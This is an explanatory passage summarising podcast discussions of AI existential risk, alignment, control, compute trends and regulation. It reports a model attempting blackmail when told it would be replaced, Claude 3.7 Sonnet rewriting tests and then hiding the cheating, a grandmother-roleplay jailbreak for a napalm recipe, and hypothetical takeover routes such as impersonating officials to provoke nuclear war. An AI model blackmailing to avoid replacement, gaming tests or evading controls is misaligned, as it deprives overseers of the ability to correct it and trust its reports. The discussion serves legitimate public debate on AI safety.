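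Greenberg pressed Leahy on how an agent gets from making money to killing everyone. Leahy asked him to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who don't sleep, have no conscience, and are all trying to maximize money. Greenberg broke this into steps, saying the copies could plausibly make a billion dollars, use it to run 100,000 copies, and have those build a drone army.

Each step sounds plausible, but if each has an 80% chance of succeeding (an invented figure), the chance of all three is about 51%, and a plan with ten such steps has only an 11% chance. Leahy didn't rely on any one route. He couldn't predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but he knew Carlsen would win. Having many routes does help. But chess players start with equal pieces, and Carlsen could lose to a club player if he began without his queen and rooks. A program that starts without factories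 or an army has a similar handicap, and the argument depends on how much intelligence can make up for it.

Greenberg also asked why an AI would go to such extremes when people who want money don't. Leahy said that most people try for a while and then settle, whereas AI would be more like speedrunners, who spend years shaving seconds off their time in a video game. Greenberg thought people hold back because they have many competing drives, including concern for others. He said that even an Olympic athlete wouldn't destroy the world for a medal. Leahy agreed, but said the athlete would trample an ants' nest for one, and that nobody knew how to make a machine care about people more than the athlete cares about ants.

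### Why not just turn it off?

Many people new to the subject suggest switching off any AI that misbehaves. Leahy first answered with the old argument about Miles's tea-making robot, using coffee instead of tea. He then added a newer argument, that people won't press the button. Companies' share prices depend on these systems, and hobbyists run open models on their own computers. Greenberg added that if 90% of companies install an off switch, the other 10% can still cause the disaster. Leahy also said that researchers had "no idea" what goes on inside a neural network, which he changed to "basically no idea" when Greenberg called it an exaggeration. For that reason, he doubted that anyone would notice the danger in time.

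Darren McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, an introduction to AI risk, made the social argument more carefully in the 2023 episode *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined*. His example was the internet, which has no off switch. Hospitals and businesses depend on it, countries would have to agree on when to shut it down, and terrorists would try to get hold of the switch. McKee expected AI to become just as hard to give up. Greenberg pointed out that the internet, unlike an AI agent, doesn't try to outwit the people shutting it down.

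The analogy fits AI as a whole better than it fits any single system. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. But when it removed GPT-4o itself that August, so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers.

In *Letting ChatGPT make your decisions for you*, released on 30 March 2023, the early YouTube star Dax Flame explained that he was broke and was letting ChatGPT direct his life and channel for a year. If it ever told him to do something like commit murder, he would post a video called "code red" and stop. This safeguard works against outrageous orders but not against pleasant advice that is slightly wrong. He said that ChatGPT's advice had been good so far and that his channel was growing.

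### Faster or slower?

Hoffman and Leahy never debated each other, but each of Hoffman's premises can be set against what Leahy and Greenberg said.

Leahy didn't dispute that AI could bring great benefits, and delaying it would mean losing some of them. If the benefits would last for 100 years, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. The lost benefits are a decisive reason not to delay only for someone who already thinks the risk is tiny or that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

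Greenberg had a good answer to the claim that bigger models are easier to align. He said that as models improve, alignment gets easier but failures become more dangerous. If failures become half as likely but ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times greater. ChatGPT had refused to give one user a recipe for napalm, then supplied it when asked to play a grandmother reading a bedtime story. Hoffman replied that such tricks would get harder and that anyone could find the recipe on Google. Greenberg imagined a later model that orders the ingredients and hides their purpose. Hoffman called this "a great point" and said his main worry about AI was that it would help bad people.

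Leahy's more basic objection was that a model that understands people better won't necessarily be more likely to do what they want. ChatGPT could already describe what its makers wanted, but it still misbehaved when somebody found the right prompt.

Hoffman's best argument was that if the people who worry about safety pause and everyone else carries on, the careless ones win. Greenberg suggested that the letter called for a pause only on releasing new systems, not on research. Hoffman was closer to the truth, since the letter called for labs to stop training. But it also called for the pause to include all the key developers, with governments stepping in if they refused. Hoffman's argument works against a voluntary pause by a few careful companies, but much less well against one required by law.

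Leahy wanted the law to restrain AI developers. Some of them had said publicly that their systems might wipe out humanity, and he compared them to drunk drivers whose keys somebody should take away. He admitted that coordination is hard but gave little evidence that countries could manage it. McKee later offered some, including the recovery of the ozone layer and the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Both are encouraging, but fridge makers could replace ozone-destroying chemicals with others that worked, and nobody has an equally useful substitute for advanced AI.

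Hoffman also thought developers learn what goes wrong mostly by releasing systems, and compared AI to cars, which kill about 40,000 Americans a year while engineers keep making them safer. This approach is reasonable for chatbots, but it doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Hoffman said such a disaster was too distant and uncertain to guide decisions.

Leahy argued more convincingly than Hoffman about whether speed makes AI safer, but Hoffman was right that a pause by the careful companies alone could backfire. Whether to slow down depends mainly on whether governments can make everyone do it, and neither man settled that question.

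Of the five guests whose AI arguments this section covers, only Hoffman argued against the case for existential risk. He compared it to a story about an angry volcano god, which isn't true just because it's easy to tell. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long criticized predictions of a sudden AI takeover, appeared in September, but his episode's title was about prediction markets. After the Rutt episode, Greenberg told a listener that he worried more about AI, bioterrorism and new viruses than about climate change.

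### Leahy's plan to build a safer system

Conjecture was working on "cognitive emulation", or CoEm, which Leahy first summarized as building systems as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg said he didn't understand this, because even an old chess computer is superhuman at chess. Leahy rephrased the goal as building systems that solve problems the way humans do.

Someone who can't read code can't check a program that GPT-4 writes for them. If they ask GPT-4 to explain the program, nothing guarantees that the explanation is true, and GPT-4 may give a completely different one if asked again. A CoEm system would produce the program along with a record of the reasoning that actually led to it. The user could click on any decision to see the evidence and logic behind it. The system would be software with neural networks as components, rather than one giant network.

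Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works this way. No one person understands every part of a laptop, but someone can explain each part, from the physics of its transistors to its operating system. Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain and work out the justification later. Leahy agreed, and said neural networks would supply the hunches. He stressed that people pass their results to each other in language, which forces them to work in small steps that others can check.

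The laptop example shows that people can build complicated things while someone understands every step. It doesn't show how to make a neural network work that way, or how to tell a true record of its reasoning from a convincing but false one, which are the hard parts. Leahy described the complete system as hypothetical.

Leahy acknowledged that CoEm would not solve alignment. In his example, an aligned system asked to shoot its owner in the foot would refuse and bring flowers, while a CoEm system "takes off the whole leg". CoEm was meant to let one person do the work of a thousand, without inventing anything that von Neumann couldn't have. But Leahy had also said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, so limiting the system to human intelligence wouldn't make it safe. Its safety would have to come from having no goals of its own and from careful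 owners. Leahy warned that anyone who put it in an AutoGPT-style loop and asked for nanotechnology would break its limits. He wanted a lab to guard it as closely as a state secret and use it to work out real alignment.

Answering a listener after the Hoffman episode, Greenberg said that AI safety researchers don't criticize each other's plans nearly enough. CoEm is the kind of plan that would benefit from more criticism.

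### Hernandez's three trends

Leahy had asked why progress would stop. In Greenberg's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (24 August 2023), Danny Hernandez, who had measured AI progress at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, gave numbers for what was driving it. Like Sutskever, he thought bigger training runs reliably produce better models. He calculated the growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three factors: chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

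| Trend | Rate Hernandez gave | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Twice as efficient every two years | 1.4 times |
| Spending on the largest models | Two to four times a year, down from about eight | 2 to 4 times |
| Algorithms | Twice as efficient every 16 months, or every 9 to 12 on newer estimates | 1.7 to 2.5 times |

The algorithm figure comes from image recognition. Hernandez tracked how much computing power it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 program that got researchers excited about neural networks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the computing power needed for one translation test by a factor of about 50 in a year. The researchers who built a model called Chinchilla later found that developers had been making models too big and training them too briefly. Fixing that made training another three or four times more efficient.

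The three trends multiply to about 4.8 times a year at the slow end (1.4 × 2 × 1.7) and 14 times a year at the fast end (1.4 × 4 × 2.5). Hernandez put the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at 300 to 600 times, so another jump that size would take about two to four years. He expected one every two years if the rates stayed constant, but he had just said that spending growth had slowed.

For 2012 to 2018, he estimated growth of about 40,000-fold from spending (he also said 37,000), 8-fold from hardware and 44-fold from algorithms, which multiply to about 14 million. That total is probably too high, because at one doubling every 16 months, algorithms improve only about 23-fold in six years, which lowers the total to about 7 million.

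Hernandez thought hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving at the same rate for 10 or 20 years, but he was less sure about spending. The most expensive models cost perhaps $20 million to $100 million to train. If that cost started at $100 million and quadrupled every year, it would pass $20 billion, the price of a new chip factory, in about four years. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still rise by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year.

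In June, Hoffman had said that a human-level AI costing $200 an hour to run would change society much less than a cheap one. Greenberg replied that cheaper computing would quickly bring the price down to $100, then $50, then $25. At Hernandez's rate of hardware improvement, those three halvings would take six years, though better algorithms could shorten that.

More effective compute doesn't automatically make models more useful. Rutt guessed that it took eight times the resources to make a model a little more than twice as capable. Greenberg asked whether developers might run out of text to train on. Hernandez thought that was possible but not the most likely obstacle. He compared language models to voice recognition, which improved steadily for years and suddenly became popular when it reached about 95% accuracy. He said the average over many tests rises smoothly, but nobody can reliably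 predict a particular ability. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI could do his job and all his colleagues' jobs within ten years.

### McKee on imagination and control

McKee, whose episode came out on 7 December, thought many people dismiss AI risk because they can't picture it. His example was *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, which didn't mention a pandemic. This is a better example of inattention than of a failure to imagine a risk, since epidemiologists had been imagining pandemics for decades. When McKee said the world was no better prepared for the next one, Greenberg told him, "I'm not sure that I believe that you believe that." McKee then called the picture mixed.

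Greenberg said that any detailed story about an AI disaster is probably wrong and people will find flaws in it, but that without a story they have nothing to picture. Leahy had refused to give a scenario for the same reason. McKee suggested varying the amount of detail by audience. He also recommended foresight exercises, in which people suppose that AGI arrives in 10, 20 or 30 years and work out what must have happened first. Greenberg asked how anyone could tell the likely scenarios from the rest. McKee had no real method, and said the exercise was mainly useful for exposing assumptions.

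McKee defined alignment as whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and control as whether we can stop it if it doesn't. The usual disaster scenario requires both to fail. If there is a 20% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that people then can't stop the system (both figures are invented), the risk of disaster is 10%. The chance that people can't stop the system matters most when it is very capable, because a misaligned one may hide the problem until it is too late.

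Greenberg pointed out that this division misses the danger of a company using a billion AIs, all perfectly aligned with its wishes, to run the world. McKee agreed that the phrase "what we want" hides a disagreement about who "we" are. He said that four people can struggle to agree on a pizza, and that nobody elected the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Greenberg also doubted that safety tests would give any warning if a system suddenly became far more capable. McKee proposed that, before training a model, companies write down what it will be able to do, and get less freedom if they are wrong. Hernandez's evidence suggests that many would be wrong, because particular abilities are hard to predict. The rule would therefore be very strict, though it would also show how little the companies knew about what they were building.

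McKee wrote for general readers, so he left out terms like "orthogonality thesis" and tried his examples on friends who knew nothing about AI. To explain how a machine can meet a target without doing what people intended, he described someone who tidies up for a party by stuffing everything into a closet. His AI example was a program that was told not to lose at Tetris and paused the game forever. He spent about a paragraph on consciousness, because something can do plenty of harm without being conscious, as a virus can.

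## Episodes from 2024 to 2026

Hoffman and Leahy had left open whether governments could make everyone slow down. In 2024 and 2025, the charity founder Kat Woods, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued on the podcast that governments could. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy in Washington, thought a binding agreement with China would be very hard to get.

### Woods on why AI should slow down

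In Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), Woods, who runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear, described AI development as the creation of a new species. AI systems were scoring above 100 on IQ tests, so she considered them smarter than roughly half of humanity. Greenberg doubted that one scale could measure something superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others. Woods agreed, and added that IQ is useful for people because those who are good at one kind of question tend to be good at the rest. That correlation may not hold for machines, so by her own reasoning the IQ scores are weak evidence for her comparison with humans.

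She worried less about AGI than about a "minimum viable x-risk", meaning any arrangement of AI systems that could kill everyone. The systems might not need to be superhuman. A dictator with a billion well-coordinated copies of an AI as smart as Einstein might be enough.

Greenberg said Woods's first scenarios, which included poison in every water supply, felt like magic. He asked for a path from GPT-4 to disaster in which people could picture every step. Woods suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, and Greenberg filled in the details. A very persuasive model could email officials while posing as their colleagues and stoke fears of an attack. It might also be a superb hacker, because hacking rewards detailed knowledge and these models have trained on manuals that no human bothers to read. His version is more convincing than hers, since people already impersonate officials and break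 into government systems. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and Woods said little about how the AI would deal with them.

Asked why an AI would want any of this when almost no human does, Woods pointed to indifference, saying that people are causing a mass extinction without hating animals, because they want the land. Greenberg suggested that this might just be a human failing, then relied on Miles's 2021 point that pushing very hard on one goal usually sacrifices everything else.

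Woods feared a near miss even more than extinction. She said that if Meta built a superintelligence whose goal was clicks on Facebook ads, it might keep people alive in terrible conditions to click on them. She compared this to pigs, which fare worse than ants because humans want something from pigs.

### Toner on boards, China and Congress

Toner served on OpenAI's board for two and a half years and helped fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within a week. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she said that people who had bad things to say about a powerful person kept quiet while they expected that person to stay in power. OpenAI had designed its unusual corporate structure to put the public interest first, but the structure failed under pressure.

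Greenberg wondered whether any structure could resist so much money. Toner thought money mattered a lot while companies needed investors to pay for data centers, but she also thought that the more people who must agree to a decision, the more obvious the case for it has to be. In an invented example, if five people each have an independent 80% chance of recognizing a danger, all five will recognize it about a third of the time. She expected the need for agreement to hamper decisions about AI that is unsafe but not blatantly so.

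Greenberg had once sat on a board whose near-unanimous votes hid disagreement. Members voted with the expected majority because opposing it would lose them goodwill and change nothing. Toner said that within hours of Altman's firing, the public had settled on a story about safety versus progress, which she called "not at all connected to reality". She explained why the story was wrong, but she didn't say why the board had shared so little, so listeners didn't learn what should replace it.

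She said that Washington's national security officials already saw nearly everything as a competition with China, and readily saw AI the same way. The US was ahead and China was a "fast follower". OpenAI had introduced models that reason through a problem step by step, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had more or less reproduced them within a few months.

Toner compared AI competition to hiking in deep snow, where the leader has the hard job of finding and flattening a path. She preferred this to the usual image of two racing cars side by side, where if one hesitates, the other shoots past. If she is right, a slower leader also slows the follower, which weakens a common argument against slowing down. But during a long pause, a follower only months behind would soon catch up and could start making advances of its own.

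Greenberg raised the view that only the most advanced models matter, because anything a country deploys is soon out of date. Toner said that this makes sense if AI is about to improve explosively, which she thought possible but not very likely. Otherwise, she said, a two-year lead is little help in a war if the other side's military is better at using AI.

She was pessimistic about any treaty in which both countries promise not to build something they both want. UN talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for about a decade, partly because of disagreement over how to define them. The proposed test was whether a human chooses the target, but someone who approves every target a machine suggests would pass it while contributing almost nothing. She had more hope for conversations between technical experts and for voluntary declarations, such as an American one on military AI that more than 40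 other countries had joined.

Toner said that members of Congress often worried about deepfakes and privacy, but few worried about superintelligence. When Greenberg asked whether there was political will to regulate AI, she laughed and said no, though she thought individual states might act. He pointed out that surveys showed plenty of public concern, and Woods had cited such surveys as a reason for hope. Toner replied that at most 1% of people named AI or technology as a top political issue. Voters who want regulation can still choose their representatives for other reasons.

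### Aguirre on autonomy and control

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he distinguished between AI that is safe and AI that is under control. Children are usually safe with their parents but don't control them. An employee who follows orders from a boss whose aims they dislike is under control but not aligned. Aguirre compared trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. Like Yampolskiy, he thought people couldn't do it, so survival would depend on alignment.

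Greenberg objected that a genie is enormously powerful but still serves whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre asked him to imagine an employee who thinks and moves a thousand times faster than the boss. If the boss slept for eight hours, the wait would feel like about 11 months to the employee. Even a loyal employee would find waiting for answers maddening and would start guessing.

Greenberg's own example needed only existing technology. He imagined giving a language model access to his email and bank account, telling it to make money and going to bed. By morning it might have done 20,000 things. Checking each one for a minute would take him about eight working weeks.

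Aguirre called autonomy and control "almost antithetical" because autonomy means acting without human input and control requires that input. That is true of step-by-step supervision, but people also exert control by setting limits in advance. A bank can let a trader work alone all day and still cap the trader's losses. Greenberg could likewise give the model an account with $50 in it. Such limits become less reliable as a system gets better at finding ways around them, which is why Aguirre worried most about autonomy in systems that are also highly intelligent and general.

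He was happy with systems that lack at least one of those properties. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive. Aguirre wanted developers to start with a problem and build only what it requires. "You don't need Einstein to pick your recipes", he said. Greenberg said that companies could earn more from a system that does everything. Aguirre agreed, and concluded that the market wouldn't produce safer designs without help from the law.

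Greenberg also asked about Hoffman's hope that smarter models would be easier to control because they would understand people better. Aguirre replied, much as Leahy had, that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Anthropic had recently reported a test in which a model learned that a new system would replace it and tried to blackmail the developer. Earlier models hadn't done this, and Aguirre thought they weren't smart enough to come up with it. The test is good evidence that new abilities bring new ways to misbehave, but it doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

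He did see signs that models' ethics were becoming more coherent as the models improved. His best hope was that a superintelligence would arrive at moral principles that favor human survival, much as some people have come to care about insects. He doubted that developers could set its values once and have them last, since a society of AIs running at 50 times human speed would go through a century of cultural change in two years. Greenberg read aloud part of a long conversation between two Anthropic models. The conversation began with polite questions about being an AI and ended with spiral symbols and the words "perfect, complete, eternal".

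Aguirre feared that people would use AI to pursue simple targets, such as revenue or attention, much harder than they do now. This worried him more than a rogue superintelligence. Social media companies had already shown the results of optimizing for attention. He also worried that a country might attack a rival's AI project for fear of what it would produce, and that this could escalate into war.

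### Karnofsky on research, and Aguirre on forecasting

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. In the episode *The most important century* (2025), Greenberg asked him why each researcher achieves less as a field matures, and whether "a swarm of AI systems" could speed research up.

According to the summary in Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century* (2025), Karnofsky answered the first with "low-hanging fruit", the idea that early researchers make the easiest and most basic discoveries, so their successors have to work harder for each new one. On this view, modern scientists needn't be less talented than the famous names of the past. He also argued that economic growth of a few percent a year can't continue for 10,000 years, because even at 2% the economy would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe has only about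 10⁸⁰ atoms.

As research problems get harder, AI could compensate by supplying more researchers. How much that would help depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. Suppose, for illustration, that each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before. If the first takes one unit of work, the first ten take 1,023 units and the next ten take about a million, so a thousand times as much research would only double the number of discoveries. If difficulty rises more slowly, the same number of AI researchers would make far more discoveries.

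Karnofsky's critical threshold was AI that could do the work of the best human AI research teams, because such AI could improve itself. He guessed that superintelligence would follow in six to twelve months.

Aguirre, who co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus, trusts combined forecasts more than one person's guess. He told Clearer Thinking that almost nobody can consistently beat the site's combined predictions, so people should treat it as a kind of Wikipedia of the future. The best available forecast can still be badly wrong if most forecasters err in the same direction. Even superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, have underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. When Greenberg asked why prediction markets had disappointed their early fans, Aguirre said that a forecast is only one part of a decision, and that people often need many detailed forecasts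 quickly. He expected AI forecasters to provide them. The economist Eva Vivalt discussed a narrower use of forecasting, predicting the results of research.

### Soares on AI that is grown

Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he said that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods "would be a death sentence".

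Soares's argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a neural network to fit its data, but they don't write or understand the resulting network, so they can't correct misbehavior by finding and changing a faulty line of code. OpenAI told a version of ChatGPT to stop flattering users, but Soares said this largely failed. Elon Musk's company retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", and Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

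Greenberg listed many ways developers shape a model after it has learned to predict text, including examples of good answers, human ratings and written instructions. Soares replied that these methods leave older habits in place. For example, a model asked for a legal brief may invent court cases even if its user has told it to admit when it doesn't know something. Soares acknowledged that nobody knows for sure why, but his best guess was that training on text had given the model a drive to produce what a lawyer would write, and a finished brief never includes "I don't know". A less dramatic explanation is that the model can't reliably distinguish cases it remembers from cases it is making up.

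Soares then compared AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so when such food was scarce. Once people had the technology, they made Oreos and birth control. The small mismatch between what humans wanted and what evolution selected for grew as they gained more options. Soares expected a similar mismatch to grow in an AI that seems helpful in training.

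Greenberg's best objection was that developers had far better control over GPT-5 than over GPT-3. Soares said we would see this whether models care about helping or merely have strange drives that coincide with helpfulness during training. If such improvement is 95% likely under the first theory and 90% likely under the second (both figures are invented), seeing it hardly changes the odds between them. Soares thought odd failures were more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can say, when asked, that they shouldn't.

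This is a good reply, but it gives one kind of evidence much more weight than the other. Odd failures should become rarer and milder if developers are fixing the problem, while new ones should keep appearing as models get smarter if developers are only hiding it. A fair test would compare failures across several generations of models rather than collect the most alarming ones.

### Disputes over the evolution analogy

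Karnofsky thought natural selection was "a bit of a worst case" for how to train an AI. The post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar criticism of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. It compares gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to improve its score, to a breeder's work. Unlike evolution, a breeder has a purpose and can change course after seeing a bad result.

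Dogs are an encouraging example, since breeders turned wolves into animals that mostly do what people want. Soares made the opposite point by putting humans in the wolves' place. He feared that an AI that cared about us a little would remake us to suit its other preferences. The first comparison is probably closer to how companies train models, but breeders can select only for behavior they see, and they have always been smarter than their dogs.

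*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the claim that evolution failed to align humans. It measures success by something like the number of gene copies, with extinction as complete failure. By that measure evolution has done very well, since there are about eight billion humans. Soares would point to falling birth rates and the lack of any rush to donate to sperm banks. He is judging what humans want, while the paper is judging how far their genes have spread, and humans can spread their genes without wanting to. An AI may soon have far more options, so what it wants seems the better guide to what it will do.

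In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) argued that natural selection tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive, so it matters whether an AI evolved by natural selection. Soares's argument, which also draws on evolution, requires only that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended, not that the AI be selfish.

Greenberg asked why such an AI wouldn't eventually decide it had enough. Soares replied that people who stop chasing a career go after something else, such as time with their families. He added that companies could build an AI with no ambition, but that it wouldn't make them much money.

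A listener had complained that climate scientists offer data while AI researchers offer vague arguments. Soares described a nation that tests a would-be dictator by letting him run a village for a week. He behaves well, but he would do that whether he was kind or just waiting for more power. The analogy explains why a reassuring test proves little, but someone could also use it to excuse a theory from ever being tested. His better answer was the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests its code had to pass. When a user objected, it apologized and then hid the cheating more carefully.

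### How a limit on AI would work

Woods wanted regulators to treat AI like a new medicine, which companies must show to be safe before they sell it. She also suggested banning the training of any model with more computing power than ChatGPT had needed, and making chips that someone could switch off remotely.

Aguirre had a more detailed plan, in which governments would cap computing power as a backstop against superintelligence and set safety standards, including a requirement that people can control the system. A company whose AI was autonomous, general and highly intelligent would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the AI caused even if the company had been careful. Designs that lacked one of those properties would face milder rules. Greenberg noted that this would give companies a financial reason to care about risk. Liability would work badly for the worst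 risks, though, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

Soares wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence research. Countries would monitor AI chips and data centers, and companies could keep running existing models but not train new ones.

All three plans depend on advanced chips being scarce. Toner explained that nearly all of them, including Nvidia's best, come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch. But better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed cap on computing power. At the slower rate Hernandez gave, the same result would take about one-thirteenth of the computing power after five years. Aguirre accepted that algorithms would improve, but doubted that they could replace computing power without limit. Soares was less comfortable, because a human brain runs on about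 as much power as a light bulb. He thought a ban would get harder to enforce every year.

As examples of useful technologies that countries have held back, Woods cited human cloning, Aguirre cited genetic changes that people would pass on to their children, and Greenberg cited supersonic passenger flight. None of these promised as much money or power as AI. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and few countries have them. Woods thought AI would be even easier to contain, because North Korea could copy the bomb, whereas a country that broke an AI pause would have to invent the next step itself. She also cited biological weapons, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing the treaty that banned them.

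Greenberg asked all three about countries that refuse to take part. Woods expected the countries that paused first to press others to join, as Britain did after it abolished slavery. She said American and Chinese leaders both claimed to be racing only because the other country was. Greenberg asked whether the leaders wanted to stop or just didn't want to fall behind, and she admitted they might only be saying the right thing.

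Soares would start with diplomacy and, if it failed, use sabotage, as governments have against Iran's nuclear program. Greenberg suggested that the leading labs could instead work together and proceed slowly. Soares said this would still kill everyone, because humanity normally learns by trial and error and wouldn't get a second try.

Aguirre gave the best answer to Toner's doubts about treaties. He agreed that a deal was unlikely while both governments believed that superintelligence would give them control of the world. But he argued that if each concluded it couldn't control such a system, neither would want one, and the agreement would mostly have to stop everyone else from building one. His plan therefore depends on convincing both governments that they couldn't control superintelligence, a claim many AI developers reject.

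Karnofsky offered an alternative to waiting for such an agreement. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he was excited about, including training deceptive models to learn how to detect them. Soares had spent years on alignment research, and his team had looked for a simple mathematical model of an AI that lets people correct its goals, but they kept finding holes in the proposed solutions. He compared asking for the most promising technical approach to asking medieval alchemists for their best plan to make gold, when failure would kill everyone. He would rather find ways to make humans smarter, so that they could solve the problem during a ban.

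### Other guests

The show notes for Emmett Shear's episode include a question about types of AI risk. Shear was OpenAI's interim chief executive for two and a half days after Altman's firing. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), was a guest in August 2024. Adam Russell discussed a position between doom and optimism, and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with Leahy, talked about institutions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed AI firms in an episode released in December 2024.

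Kristian Rönn talked about the competitive pressure that makes agreements hard to reach. He said he had gone into climate work because he wanted to "crack the formula of global governance", and climate was where governments were making the most progress on it.

In early 2026, the journalist Evan Ratliff came on Clearer Thinking to discuss an AI version of himself that he had made. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked about an international agreement on AI. Other episodes that year covered AI's effects on ordinary life. The economist Anton Korinek discussed jobs, and Claire Boine discussed people's attachment to chatbots.
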